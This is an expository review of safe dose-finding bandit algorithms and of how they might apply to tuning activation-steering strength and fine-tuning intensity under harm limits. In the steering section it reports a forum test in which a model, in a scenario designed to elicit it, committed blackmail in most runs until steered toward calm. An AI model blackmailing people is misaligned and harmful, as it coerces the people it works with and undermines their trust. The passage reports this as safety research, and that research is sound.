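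Gangrade and Saligrama compared the two on a simulated problem with nine amounts and nine limits, running each algorithm 100 times for 50,000 rounds. Neither ever exceeded a limit, although they had set the confidence level to allow a 10% chance of failure. This suggests that the margins are wider than they need to be, at least on this problem. S-COLTS had slightly lower regret and ran about five times faster.

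If the baseline is an existing treatment, its exact harm is unknown, so S-COLTS must first estimate how far that harm is below the limit, a distance called Γ. The algorithm repeats the baseline until its lower estimate of Γ is at least half its upper estimate. This takes roughly 19,000 rounds if Γ is 0.10, there is one limit, the accepted chance of failure is 5%, and the noise is at the level assumed in the proofs. Yes-or-no outcomes are less noisy, and a rule adjusted for them would need about 4,700 rounds. Later, the algorithm returns to the baseline whenever its uncertainty about the baseline exceeds a third of the estimated Γ. *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a similar warm-up rule and scaling step for a quantum version of the problem.

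With probability at least 1 − δ, S-COLTS has zero cumulative violation, and its regret is at most of the order of

(1 + Δ/Γ)·√(d³T) + (Δ/Γ)·d²/Γ,

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here Δ is the benefit lost by using the baseline instead of the best safe mixture. For the two drugs and a baseline of no treatment, Δ is 0.42 and Γ is 0.20, so the first factor is 3.1. A baseline with a benefit of 0.32 and a harm of 0.18 looks better, but its factor is 1 + 0.10/0.02 = 6. The best treatment already in use may therefore be a poor baseline if it leaves little room below the limit.

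Scaling back requires intermediate settings between the baseline and the proposed setting. A dose can be halved, but there is no obvious halfway point between two system prompts. An operator could choose randomly between the baseline and the proposal, with probabilities that keep the expected harm within the limit before the choice is made. But anyone who then got the proposal would face its full risk.

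### When nobody knows a safe setting

Without a baseline, the first action is a guess, so no algorithm can guarantee zero violation. The other two versions of COLTS are designed to make total violation grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that the average violation per round shrinks towards zero.

E-COLTS assumes that some unknown mixture lies strictly within every limit. It usually plays the mixture from step 3 without scaling it back. Some draws of the harm weights leave no acceptable mixture, so the algorithm also sets aside rounds for trying a fixed set of mixtures in turn. The proofs require many of these rounds, which could be nearly half of the total with nine amounts, nine limits and 50,000 rounds. Gangrade and Saligrama expect most of this exploration to be unnecessary in practice and left it out of their simulations.

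R-COLTS assumes only that some mixture meets the limits, even with no margin. Instead of exploring on a schedule, it draws many sets of weights in each round, solves the problem for each set, and uses the solution with the highest predicted benefit. The proof requires about 70 draws in the thousandth round, and the number grows logarithmically with the round number.

The bounds below omit logarithmic factors and terms that hardly grow with T, though those terms can still be large. The one for E-COLTS contains 1/Γ⁴, which is 10,000 when Γ is 0.10.

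| Method | Needed beforehand | Regret | Cumulative violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-LTS | A safe baseline | (1 + Δ/Γ)·√(d³T) | 0 |
| S-COLTS | A safe baseline | (1 + Δ/Γ)·√(d³T) | 0 |
| E-COLTS | Some mixture strictly within the limits exists | (1 + Δ/Γ)·√(d³T), for the most favourable such mixture | √(d³T) |
| R-COLTS | Some mixture meets the limits | √(d³T) | √(d³T) |
| DOSS | Some mixture meets the limits | d·√T | d·√T |

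The total violation can be substantial even when its bound is proportional to √T. In the nine-limit simulation, the version without scaling or repeated draws had a median regret of about 600 after 50,000 rounds, but its cumulative violation was roughly 3,300, going by the scale that Gangrade and Saligrama give. That is an average excess of about 0.07 per round over a limit of 0.27. One or two extra draws per round lowered the regret noticeably and raised the violation slightly. S-COLTS had no violation on the same problem, which is a good reason to use it when a safe baseline is available.

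### The square-root barrier

Chen and colleagues proved that, for every algorithm, there is a problem on which regret, cumulative violation or both grow at least in proportion to √T. Their example involves a single amount x between 0 and 1. The benefit is x, the harm is a·x, and the limit on harm is 0.25. The unknown weight a is either (1 + κ)/2 or (1 − κ)/2 for a small κ.

With κ = 0.01, the best safe amount is about 0.495 in the first case and 0.505 in the second. Telling the two cases apart takes on the order of 1/κ² rounds, or 10,000. Until then, the algorithm's choice between them is largely a guess. If it stays below the midpoint and the drug is the milder one, it loses at least 0.005 of benefit per round, or about 50 over 10,000 rounds. If it goes above the midpoint and the drug is the more harmful one, it exceeds the limit by at least 0.0025 per round, or about 25 in total. For a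 million rounds, which is a hundred times as many, the corresponding hard case has κ = 0.001, and both totals grow tenfold, to about 500 and 250.

This barrier remains even with a safe baseline, because the amount zero is safe in both cases of the example and the proof still works. A baseline does let the algorithm keep the violation at zero and take the whole loss as regret, as S-COLTS does. Without a baseline, the early rounds put people at an unknown risk.

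The barrier comes from having to locate a point on a continuous scale. A short list of separate settings avoids it if the best setting is clearly more beneficial or clearly safer than each of the others, which is why the same three researchers could prove logarithmic bounds for such lists in their other 2022 paper. An operator who tests five fixed doses may therefore lose less in the long run than one who tries to tune the dose to the third decimal place, though the best of the five may be slightly worse than the ideal dose.

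The continuous scale also helps explain why drawing the harm at random can work here. If the harm rate drawn for the best setting is just over the limit, the algorithm can move to a slightly lower amount and lose very little. When it has to choose from a list, the same draw excludes the best setting and leaves it with a clearly worse one, as that other paper warned. R-COLTS doesn't depend on the continuous scale, because it makes dozens of draws per round and at least one will almost always allow the best setting.

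### Why the proofs tie benefit and harm together

In step 2 of S-COLTS, the same random shift raises a drug's benefit weight and lowers its weight for every harm. Gangrade and Saligrama call this coupled noise. It is meant to make the draws optimistic often enough. It is not a biological assumption, and the more effective drug may well be the more toxic one.

The proofs require at least a fixed chance in every round that, under the drawn weights, the truly best mixture is still acceptable and looks at least as good as it really is. When this happens, the algorithm picks either a mixture that is nearly as good or one with little data behind it, which is informative to try. A single shift of the weights in the right direction is enough to meet both conditions. With the noise used in the proofs, the chance of such a shift is at least 0.28, however many limits there are.

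When the draws are independent, the draw for any one harm can exclude the best mixture. If the benefit and each of nine harms independently had a 0.28 chance of a favourable draw, all ten would be favourable in about three rounds per million. Existing proofs for independent noise therefore have bounds that grow exponentially with the number of limits. With a single limit, both draws would be favourable with probability about 0.08, which weakens a bound but leaves it usable.

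If a method samples from separate posteriors for benefit and harm, the draws are naturally independent, so this gap in the theory applies. Safe-LTS avoids the gap by sampling only the benefit.

The gap may be mostly in the proofs. Gangrade and Saligrama tested the version without scaling on their nine-limit problem, using both coupled and independent noise. Independent noise had about three times the regret but roughly a third less cumulative violation, and both totals still appeared to grow more slowly than T. They attribute the difference to independent noise acting like coupled noise with smaller shifts. If so, coupling mainly traded safety for benefit in this experiment, and someone who cares more about harm might prefer independent noise.

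A second test used two amounts and between 10 and 1,000 limits arranged as a regular polygon. With coupled noise, the probability of a favourable draw stayed steady as the number of limits rose. With independent noise, the probability that the best mixture stayed acceptable and attractive fell exponentially. The probability that some mixture looked at least as good as the true best one was lower than with coupled noise, but it barely changed as limits were added. A proof based on this last probability might cover independent noise, but nobody seems to have found one.

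The simulations with nine limits used much smaller noise than the theorems require, with shifts on a scale of 0.5 instead of about 5.2. For S-COLTS, the safety guarantee still holds with this smaller noise, but the regret bounds no longer strictly apply.

### Limiting each realised outcome

Every limit so far applies to expected harm. A patient on a dose whose expected harm is acceptable can still have a very bad reaction, and higher doses may make reactions less predictable as well as worse on average. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, try to limit the harm that each patient actually experiences. Their algorithm uses an optimistic bound for benefit and a pessimistic one for harm, with no random draws, so it isn't Thompson sampling.

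In their model, a patient who receives dose α has a harm score of

g(α)·(q + noise).

Here q is the patient's expected harm at the full dose, which depends on characteristics such as blood pressure and test results. The function g is a known dose curve that rises from 0 at no dose to 1 at the full dose. It multiplies both the expected harm and the noise, so outcomes vary more at larger doses. Benefit follows the same pattern.

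A dose is safe in their sense if

g(α)·(q + s·√(2·ln(1/δ))) ≤ L,

where L is the ceiling for the harm score and s is a known bound on the size of the noise. The harm score then stays within the ceiling with probability at least 1 − δ.

For a patient with q = 0.4, noise of size s = 0.2 and a ceiling of 0.5, a limit on expected harm would allow the full dose, since 0.4 is below 0.5. If the noise is normally distributed, the patient would have a 31% chance of exceeding the ceiling at that dose. With δ = 5%, the condition above allows only g(α) = 0.56. This reduces the chance to about 0.7%, well under the accepted 5%, because the condition also has to cover noise with other distributions.

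The guarantee applies to one patient at a time, so a δ of 5% could allow around 500 breaches among 10,000 patients. A δ of 0.0005% is enough for a 95% chance of no breach in the whole group. The allowed g(α) then falls only to 0.36, provided extreme reactions are as rare as the noise bound implies.

For a yes-or-no harm, such as a dose-limiting toxicity, this kind of limit requires that a patient avoid the event with probability 1 − δ, which is the same as setting a harm limit of θ = δ. The distinction matters only for harms that come in degrees, such as a rise in liver enzymes.

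Dragazis and Pacchiano's model has a built-in safe baseline, so it doesn't require a separate one. At zero dose, the harm and the noise are both zero, so giving no treatment is always safe. The algorithm can also calculate a first dose above zero from the known bounds. If q can't exceed 1, the first patient in the example can receive a dose with g(α) = 0.34. In a language model, the natural counterpart of zero dose is zero steering, but an unsteered model can still produce harmful answers.

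The model also makes it unusually easy to learn from low doses. Because the noise shrinks with the dose, the algorithm can divide each measurement by g(α) and recover q plus the same noise as at full dose. A dose with a hundredth of the full effect would then provide as much information about toxicity as the full dose. In real patients, an effect that small would usually be indistinguishable from ordinary variation, so the assumption that noise shrinks with the dose looks like the weakest part of the model.

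In the experiments, the new algorithm exceeded the ceiling in 0.02% of rounds at each of ten ceilings from 0.1 to 1.0. A comparison algorithm that limits only expected harm exceeded it in 23.9% of rounds at the lowest ceiling and 13.2% at the highest. The comparison algorithm had an easier target, so the gap mostly reflects the difference between the targets. Dragazis and Pacchiano had no clinical data. They ran a further test of regret on data from ageing batteries, with electric current as the dose, voltage change as the benefit and temperature as the harm. They fitted a linear model to half of these data and treated it as the truth, so the test couldn't show what happens when harm isn't linear.

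### The assumptions behind the guarantees

COLTS and Safe-LTS depend mainly on linearity, which they use to predict the harm at higher amounts from results at lower ones. Suppose a drug's true harm is 0.4x² and the limit is 0.20. At x = 0.5 the harm is 0.10, so a straight line through zero predicts a harm of 0.20 at x = 1. The true harm there is 0.40, twice the limit. Testing more patients at x = 0.5 would only narrow the safety margin around the wrong prediction. Gangrade and Saligrama note that guarantees for linear Thompson sampling extend to some curved models with little change, but the experimenter still has to choose the right kind of curve.

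The safety margins also require the noise to have a known bound and to average out to zero. Harm rates easily meet the first requirement because yes-or-no outcomes are bounded. The second is harder to meet. If a judge misses a third of all harmful outputs, a true harm rate of 30% looks like 20%, and collecting more data won't correct the error.

The same setting can also affect patients differently. S-COLTS can take a patient's characteristics into account if one baseline is safe for everyone by a known margin. Gangrade and Saligrama consider this assumption unrealistic and leave the general case open. R-COLTS extends more easily to different patients, but it does not guarantee zero violation.

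Finally, the algorithms receive data on the harm from each round before choosing the next setting. In Matchpoint, those data could take up to eight weeks to arrive. If a dose harms 30% of patients and half of the patients so far were treated too recently to show it, counting them as unharmed gives an observed rate of 15%. The safety margin allows for random error, but not for this bias. Basing the bound only on patients with complete follow-up would avoid the bias, but the safe region would grow more slowly.

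## Tuning the strength of activation steering

Steering strength is more like a drug dose than the other AI settings considered here. It can be set to zero and varied continuously, so a method such as S-COLTS can scale a risky setting back towards a safe one. It is less clear that harm rises with strength the way toxicity usually rises with dose.

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining it. The model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers. Many traits seem to correspond roughly to directions in this space of numbers. To find one, researchers run the model on text that shows the trait and on text that doesn't, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a steering vector, v. The operator then adds a multiple of it to the activations,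 h, at a chosen layer:

h ← h + αv.

The number α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the trait, which has no counterpart in dosing.

Steering strength also has no common unit. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) plots "dose–response" curves for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Steering had its largest effect on a Gemma model at a strength of 2,000, but some versions of it degraded a Qwen model's text at 500. Results from one model are therefore little help in choosing which strengths to try on another.

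### What more strength does to the text

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified language model mathematically and checked the predictions on eleven real ones, with between 9 million and 8 billion parameters. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In the simplified model, the steered probability of a token works out as proportional to

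p · exp(αM),

where p is its unsteered probability and M measures how much more often the token follows text that shows the target concept than text that doesn't.

Here is an invented example with three tokens.

| Token | M | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the concept | 0 | 90.0% | 42.6% | 2.5% |
| Weakly related | 1 | 9.0% | 31.5% | 13.8% |
| Strongly related | 2 | 1.0% | 25.9% | 83.7% |

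The weakly related token becomes more likely and then less likely, because the strongly related one crowds it out. The combined probability of the two related tokens rises from 10% to 57% and then to 97.5%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this pattern is general in their model. The probability of most single tokens peaks and then falls, while that of the target concept as a whole rises along an S-shaped curve. Over a range of intermediate strengths, the concept is prominent and the vocabulary is still varied.

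Even weak steering reduces quality. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure quality by cross-entropy, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well. At small strengths the increase is proportional to α², so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the damage, whichever direction the operator steers in. At very large strengths the damage levels off because the model rescales its activations before producing output. After rescaling, a huge steering vector outweighs everything else, and the answer stops depending on the question. When the researchers steered towards "evil" at a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens included "horrifying", "terror" and "murderous".

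The real models mostly behaved as predicted. For each strength, the researchers sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts and had another language model judge whether the concept was present. The curves were usually S-shaped, though cleaner for joy than for lying. One curve rose, dipped and rose again, largely because the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil at low strengths. A more precise instruction to the judge removed most of the false early peak. Judge errors that change with strength can therefore distort the shape of a dose curve as well as its height.

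*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found a different relationship between steering strength and trait expression. Its automated evaluators scored how strongly each answer expressed a trait at strengths from 1 to 20. For most traits, the score peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell steadily. Different judges probably explain much of the disagreement. Taimeskhanov and colleagues instructed their judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a nonsensical sentence, so an incoherent answer that mentioned happiness would still count as expressing joy.

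Incoherent answers also tend to be wrong. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) tested a related technique called feature steering and found that answers with coherence scores near 1 were accurate only 30–35% of the time, compared with 70–90% for those that scored 5. The highest tolerable strength also depends on the direction of steering. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that text collapses sooner and more steeply when an operator steers a model towards an extreme persona than towards neutral behaviour.

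Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the strength in two steps. The operator first finds the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates, then searches below it for the strength that expresses the concept most while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit. This has the same form as dose-finding, which seeks the greatest effect within a limit. But the limit here protects only the quality of the text, so a clear, fluent answer that helps someone commit a crime would not count against it.

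### Side effects on other behaviours

Steering for one trait usually changes others. To find out how many, Ong, Sim and colleagues (*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, 2026) listed 67 behaviours, including empathy, persistence in debugging and strictness of refusal. They built a steering vector for each and kept the vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they were built for, which left 52 for each of two Gemma models and 47 for a Qwen model.

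The researchers applied each vector at five strengths to 96 prompts and sampled four answers per prompt at each strength. A separate language model scored each answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to score against strength, and they used the average slope across prompts as the measure of the side effect. The experiment used about 128,000 answers per model.

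Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically reliable side effect, so a typical vector changed about 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths, compared with about 0.007 for steering in a random direction. The number of effects varied widely. On the smaller Gemma model, steering for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering for detection of harmful intent changed 9. About 64% of the variation was along a single axis, from terse answers to elaborate ones.

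Many effects were also asymmetric. On the same model, steering for thoroughness made answers more open about uncertainty, but steering for openness about uncertainty made them less thorough. Among pairs with reliable effects in both directions, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. No measure of similarity between two vectors can predict this, because its value is the same in both directions.

Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a steering vector's similarity to the model's refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal. This undermines the common safety check of treating low similarity as reassuring.

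Their own forecast needs no steering at all. From 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers per model, they learned a map, W, that predicts activations four or five layers after the steering point from those at the steering point. They also trained a probe, r, for each behaviour, which recognises the behaviour from the later activations. The predicted side effect is

⟨Wv, r⟩,

which measures how far the steering vector, once carried through those layers, points in the direction the probe looks for.

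For the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the direction right 68–78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. Comparing the two steering vectors got the direction right 66–75% of the time for the tenth of pairs where that method predicted the largest effects. On matched pairs, the difference between the two methods was within the range of chance for each model. The forecast has a clearer advantage in ranking side effects, and it also covers behaviours for which no steering vector works.

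The forecast also misses most of the largest side effects. The tenth of pairs it flagged contained only 18–23% of the largest measured ones, and widening that to half of all pairs raised the share to 62–69%. The predicted sizes aren't calibrated either, so an operator can't use a forecast to predict that a harm rate will rise from 2% to 6%, or to replace the imaginary earlier patients that a harm prior represents. The forecast is probably most useful for suggesting which unintended changes the judge should look for.

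### Whether harm rises steadily with strength

The dose models of Aziz and colleagues and of Shen and colleagues assume that toxicity rises with dose. The best support for something similar in steering comes from Ong and colleagues' experiments, where scores changed fairly steadily over the strengths used. Their test rejected a straight-line fit for 12 to 23% of prompts, compared with the 5% expected by chance, and a curve typically explained only another 6 to 7.5% of the variance.

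Ong and colleagues deliberately kept that range safe by excluding strengths at which the text degenerated, meaning that it became repetitive or more than 20% harder for the unsteered model to predict. A steady change can also be a decrease, since a vector may suppress a harmful behaviour. The study scored refusal on ordinary and borderline prompts, but didn't measure the harm rate under attack from determined users.

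A wider range of strengths gives messier results. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports judges' scores at seven strengths. For one vector and set of prompts, the score for the steered behaviour was 6.71 with no steering, 7.33 at a strength of 0.5 and 6.71 again at 2. The highest score, 7.96, came from steering in the opposite direction at −2, where coherence had dropped from 6.25 to 2.96. It is hard to know what the judges' scores measure when the text is that incoherent.

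The forum post *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* reports tests of one model in a scenario designed to elicit blackmail. Without steering, the model committed blackmail 67% of the time. Steering gently towards "calm" cut this to 13%, and steering gently towards "desperate" raised it to 80%. At twice the strength, "calm" eliminated blackmail while most answers stayed coherent. Steering in a different direction also eliminated blackmail, but only because the model was producing gibberish. The author is about 80% confident that the emotional steering effect is real, but a single scenario can't show that it would carry over to others.

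Counting gibberish as harmless can badly distort a dose model. Suppose equal numbers of users receive four increasing strengths, and the harm rates are 2%, 6%, 10% and 0%, with the last at zero only because the output is gibberish. If a logistic curve is not allowed to slope downwards, its best fit to these data is a flat line at 4.5%. Every strength then appears to meet a 5% limit, including the third, which has a harm rate of 10%. An operator can avoid this by removing strengths that produce degenerate text before fitting any harm curve. If some remain, their broken answers should count as lost benefit, not as evidence of safety.

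The same steering intervention can also cause both benefit and harm. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) steered a model to agree less. Agreement fell by 88.9% on topics where the model had been agreeing sycophantically, but it also fell by 14.3% on hard facts, where agreement was correct. A judge that checked only for sycophancy would record a clear success and miss the new errors. *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* argues that safety audits of steering should report the direction of an effect and the shape of its dose-response curve, because the size of the effect at one strength isn't enough. Reporting both seems right, and would also give a dose-finding method the information it needs to choose a curve.

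### Choosing a strength while the system runs

Operators can already adjust steering online. *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (Luan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that does this for an AI agent that repairs software, a job that can take from 10 to more than 200 turns. The algorithm uses an existing steering method, TACT, which pulls activations back towards a normal band when they indicate that the agent is overthinking or overacting. Before every turn, it chooses among eight versions of the steering, such as eight correction strengths.

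The difficulty is that the agent learns whether it has solved the task only at the end, by which time several strengths may have contributed. Luan and colleagues handle this as follows:

1. Before each turn, the algorithm calculates a hint for each candidate, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the activations would stay within the normal band.
2. It combines the hints with its record from earlier tasks and picks a candidate at random, favouring those with higher scores.
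3. When the task ends, it compares the result with what the hints predicted. If one candidate was in use throughout, it credits the difference to that candidate.

The algorithm draws its random noise once per task, so it often stays with one candidate long enough for step 3 to work.

They tested the adaptive method on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. On 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the agent solved 55.0% without steering, 62.0% with the best fixed steering and 65.0% with the adaptive method. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the figures were 28.1%, 32.6% and 34.8%. The adaptive method beat the best fixed steering by only 15 tasks on SWE-bench Verified, about one standard error if the runs were independent, and by two tasks on Terminal-Bench. A simpler adaptive method that ignored the hints did no better than the best fixed steering on either set.

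In a smaller trial of five strengths on four tasks, the model solved one task at strength 1.0, the middle setting, and two at each of the other strengths. It solved the fourth task only at strength 1.5. With so few runs, these differences may be chance, but the results give no sign that benefit rises steadily with strength.

The method is a bandit algorithm but not Thompson sampling, because its probabilities come from an optimisation formula rather than a posterior. It also has no harm limit. It measures success only by the share of tasks solved, so an agent that fixed a bug but leaked a password would earn full credit. Adding a harm posterior might be easier than learning the benefits, because a harmful action often happens at an identifiable turn and the operator would know which steering strength was in use. No published study seems to have tuned steering with separate posteriors for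 benefit and harm.

### One round by hand

To illustrate such a method with invented numbers, suppose an operator is testing four strengths of a vector meant to make an assistant more helpful, with a harm limit of 5%. The harm prior for each strength is Beta(1, 19), which has a mean of 5%. If strength 2 produces 3 harmful answers in 40 exposures, its harm posterior is Beta(4, 56).

| Strength | Exposures | Helpful answers | Harmful answers | Chance that harm exceeds 5% |
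|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 200 | 8 | under 1% |
| 1 | 200 | 116 | 6 | 7.5% |
| 2 | 40 | 27 | 3 | 66% |
| 3 | 0 | – | – | 38% |

Suppose the benefit draws for strengths 0 to 3 are 0.51, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.62. With a gate threshold of 0.9, all four strengths are admissible, so the method uses strength 2, which has the highest draw. With a threshold of 0.1, only strengths 0 and 1 are admissible, so the method uses strength 1.

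A third version has no gate. It draws a harm rate for each strength as well, and allows only the strengths whose draw is within the limit. If these draws are 1.9%, 3.4%, 7.1% and 2.2%, this version rules out strength 2 and chooses strength 3, although nobody has tried it. The three versions therefore make three different choices from the same evidence.

Over many repetitions of this round, with a uniform benefit prior, the rules would choose each strength about this often:

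| Rule | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate at 0.9 | under 1% | 8% | 59% | 33% | 5.8% |
| Sampled harm rate | 5% | 47% | 24% | 24% | 4.4% |
| Gate at 0.1 | 3% | 97% | 0% | 0% | 3.1% |

The permissive gate breaks the limit on average. If strength 2 continued to harm 7.5% of users, the 0.9 gate would bar it after about 190 total exposures, including 14 harmful answers. A busy service could reach that number within minutes, so the mistake would be short-lived, but some users would still be harmed.

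Sampling the harm rate is a compromise that allows strength 2 in about a third of rounds. The average harm rate stays under 5%, but nearly a quarter of exposures still go to a strength that is probably over the limit.

The strict gate protects users best but yields the least information. It will never allow another result to be collected at strength 2, even if the three harmful answers were bad luck. It would also have barred every strength at the start, because the prior alone gives a 38% chance of exceeding the limit. To bring that chance below the 0.1 threshold, a new strength would need 26 tests in a row without a harmful answer before any user saw it.

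In the table, strength 3 looks safer than strength 2 because it has no data. Its posterior is still the prior, and the bad results at strength 2 don't affect it. A gate at 0.5 would therefore bar strength 2 and allow strength 3, which makes no sense if stronger steering does more harm.

TS_A's one-step escalation wouldn't prevent this, because users have already received strength 2 and the rule therefore allows strength 3. The rule should also let the method move up only from an admissible strength. BOIN's rule for dropping doses has the same effect.

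The other remedy is to fit one curve across all the strengths. A two-parameter logistic curve fitted to the counts in the table gives estimated harm rates of about 6% at strength 2 and 11% at strength 3. By a rough calculation, strength 3 then has an 85% chance of exceeding the limit, up from 38%, and strength 2 has a 68% chance. A gate at 0.5 would now bar both strengths, but a gate at 0.9 would still allow both.

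If a logistic curve is too rigid, an operator could use a Gaussian process, which assumes only that similar strengths give similar results. *Steer2Adapt* (2026) uses one to search for the best combination of strengths for several vectors, with 400 evaluations per search.

Engineers have developed safe versions of this kind of search for other systems. Like Safe-LTS, these start from a safe baseline and expand outwards. According to *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), such a search can find only the best setting it can reach from its starting region. If harm rises past the limit and then falls again at higher strengths, the search stops at the first crossing. That may be desirable for steering, because the output at those higher strengths could appear safe only because it is gibberish. These searches are reliably safe only if their designers correctly assume how quickly harm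 can change between neighbouring strengths. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) cites a case in which a supposedly safe search broke its limits because this assumption was wrong.

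## Tuning how far a model is fine-tuned

Fine-tuning, unlike steering, changes a model's weights. Its intensity, or how much it changes the model, depends on the number of training steps, the learning rate (the size of each step), the mix of training examples and how much each reward signal counts. A reward signal is a score for the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

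Each combination of these choices produces a separate model, which an operator can test on thousands of prompts before releasing it to users. But even a small adjustment requires building and testing another model. Scaling back towards a safe baseline, as S-COLTS does, would require one for every point along the way, so an operator will usually choose from a short list of versions.

Harm can rise with the intensity of fine-tuning, much as toxicity rises with dose. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model to classify the sentiment of sentences, using 1,000 training examples, some of which were harmful requests with harmful answers. They then gave the model 700 harmful prompts and had a classifier label its answers.

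| Harmful share of training examples | Harmful answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before this fine-tuning | 35.0% | 94.0% |
| 5% | 42.5% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 43.7% | 97.7% |
| 25% | 51.6% | 98.3% |
| 50% | 54.6% | 97.3% |

Accuracy hardly depends on the share of harmful examples, so the lowest share is the obvious choice. Choosing how far to fine-tune is harder when the same examples or rewards make a model both more useful and more harmful.

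### Separate scores for benefit and harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common form of fine-tuning. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Because a single score mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, an earlier method, Safe RLHF, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. It then trains the language model to maximise average reward while keeping average cost within a limit.

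Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the finished model meets the limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a statistical test. Their method, HC-RLHF, works as follows:

1. It sets some prompts aside for the test and trains on the rest.
2. It trains a candidate model for the highest reward, under the pessimistic condition that the average cost plus a safety margin stays within the limit.
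3. It runs the candidate on the prompts it set aside and calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost.
4. If the bound is within the limit, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the operator can go back to the original model.

Suppose the limit is zero, individual costs have a standard deviation of 3, and the accepted chance of failure is 10%. With 4,000 test prompts, a candidate passes if its average cost is below about −0.06. During training, with batches of 64 answers, the margin that worked well for Chittepu and colleagues would require an average below about −2.1. The training condition is stricter because an optimiser that tries thousands of slightly different models will find some that look safe only by luck.

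Chittepu and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times on a small model, and it never returned an unsafe model. If the runs were independent, that is just enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. But the runs resampled the same data, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. The limit of zero may also have been easy to meet. In a single comparison on a larger model, plain Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed limits of −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five.

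The limit is hard to interpret when the cost model learns only from comparisons of which of two answers is more harmful. Adding 5 to every cost would leave those comparisons unchanged, but it could make a model that passed the safety test fail it. Safe RLHF partly addresses this by also training the cost model on answers that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Chittepu and colleagues left out this extra training, so their guarantee applies to a score whose zero point is arbitrary.

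Even the extra labels may not be enough. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, point out that five answers to a prompt provide five labels but ten comparisons. The comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe answer into the unsafe range because the other answers are safer. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock and is told that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. Safe RLHF's cost model scored this harmless reply 0.80, which counts as unsafe.

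Pandit and colleagues trained a cost model on safe-or-unsafe labels alone, and it gave the same reply a score of 0.05. The model agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time. A harm posterior needs safe-or-unsafe labels because it is based on a count of harmful answers and can't use comparisons of which answer is worse.

They also replaced Safe RLHF's adjustable penalty for harm with a fixed one that applies only to the excess over the limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 10, a penalty weight of 100 ensures that the model with the best penalised score exceeds the limit by at most 0.1. The limit still applies only to average cost.

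### Keeping every trial model within the limit

These methods can pass through unsafe models on the way to a safe one. That does no harm if the operator discards the intermediate models, but it matters if real users supply the feedback for training. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore require every model that runs during training to respect the limit. Like S-COLTS, their algorithm has to start from a model already known to be safe. Each round then has four steps:

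1. Evaluators judge whether the current model's answers are acceptable. The algorithm uses their judgements to estimate the safety margin, which is how far the model's average harmlessness is above the required level, and takes a cautious lower bound.
2. The algorithm shifts the model's parameters slightly in many random directions. Evaluators compare answers from the shifted and unshifted models for helpfulness and harmlessness, which reveals the directions that improve each.
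3. The algorithm moves towards greater helpfulness, with a push away from the limit that grows as the margin shrinks. If the margin falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the push becomes ten times as strong.
4. It caps the size of the move so that no update can use up more than half of the margin.

"Zeroth-order" means the algorithm learns from the results of small shifts instead of calculating slopes directly. Both answers in a comparison use the same random seed, so any differences between them usually come from the shift.

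Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with about three billion parameters. They froze the model and trained an add-on with eight parameters for 300 rounds. Two existing scoring models generated the judgements of 256 simulated evaluators. The comparison method enforces its limit only on average over training, and 43.5% of its successive models broke the limit, based on their estimated margins. None of the new algorithm's models did, including the shifted ones, and their smallest margin was +0.025.

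The new algorithm's safety protection reduced the gain in helpfulness. Helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74 with the new algorithm and to 2.94 with the comparison method. The comparison method's models that stayed within the safety limit averaged 2.86, so its advantage didn't come only from unsafe models.

The algorithm probably could not handle ordinary fine-tuning. The experiment used nearly 160 million simulated judgements to tune eight parameters, and fine-tuning usually changes millions of parameters. In theory, one part of the number of human judgements required grows with the fifth power of the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters multiplies that part by 32.

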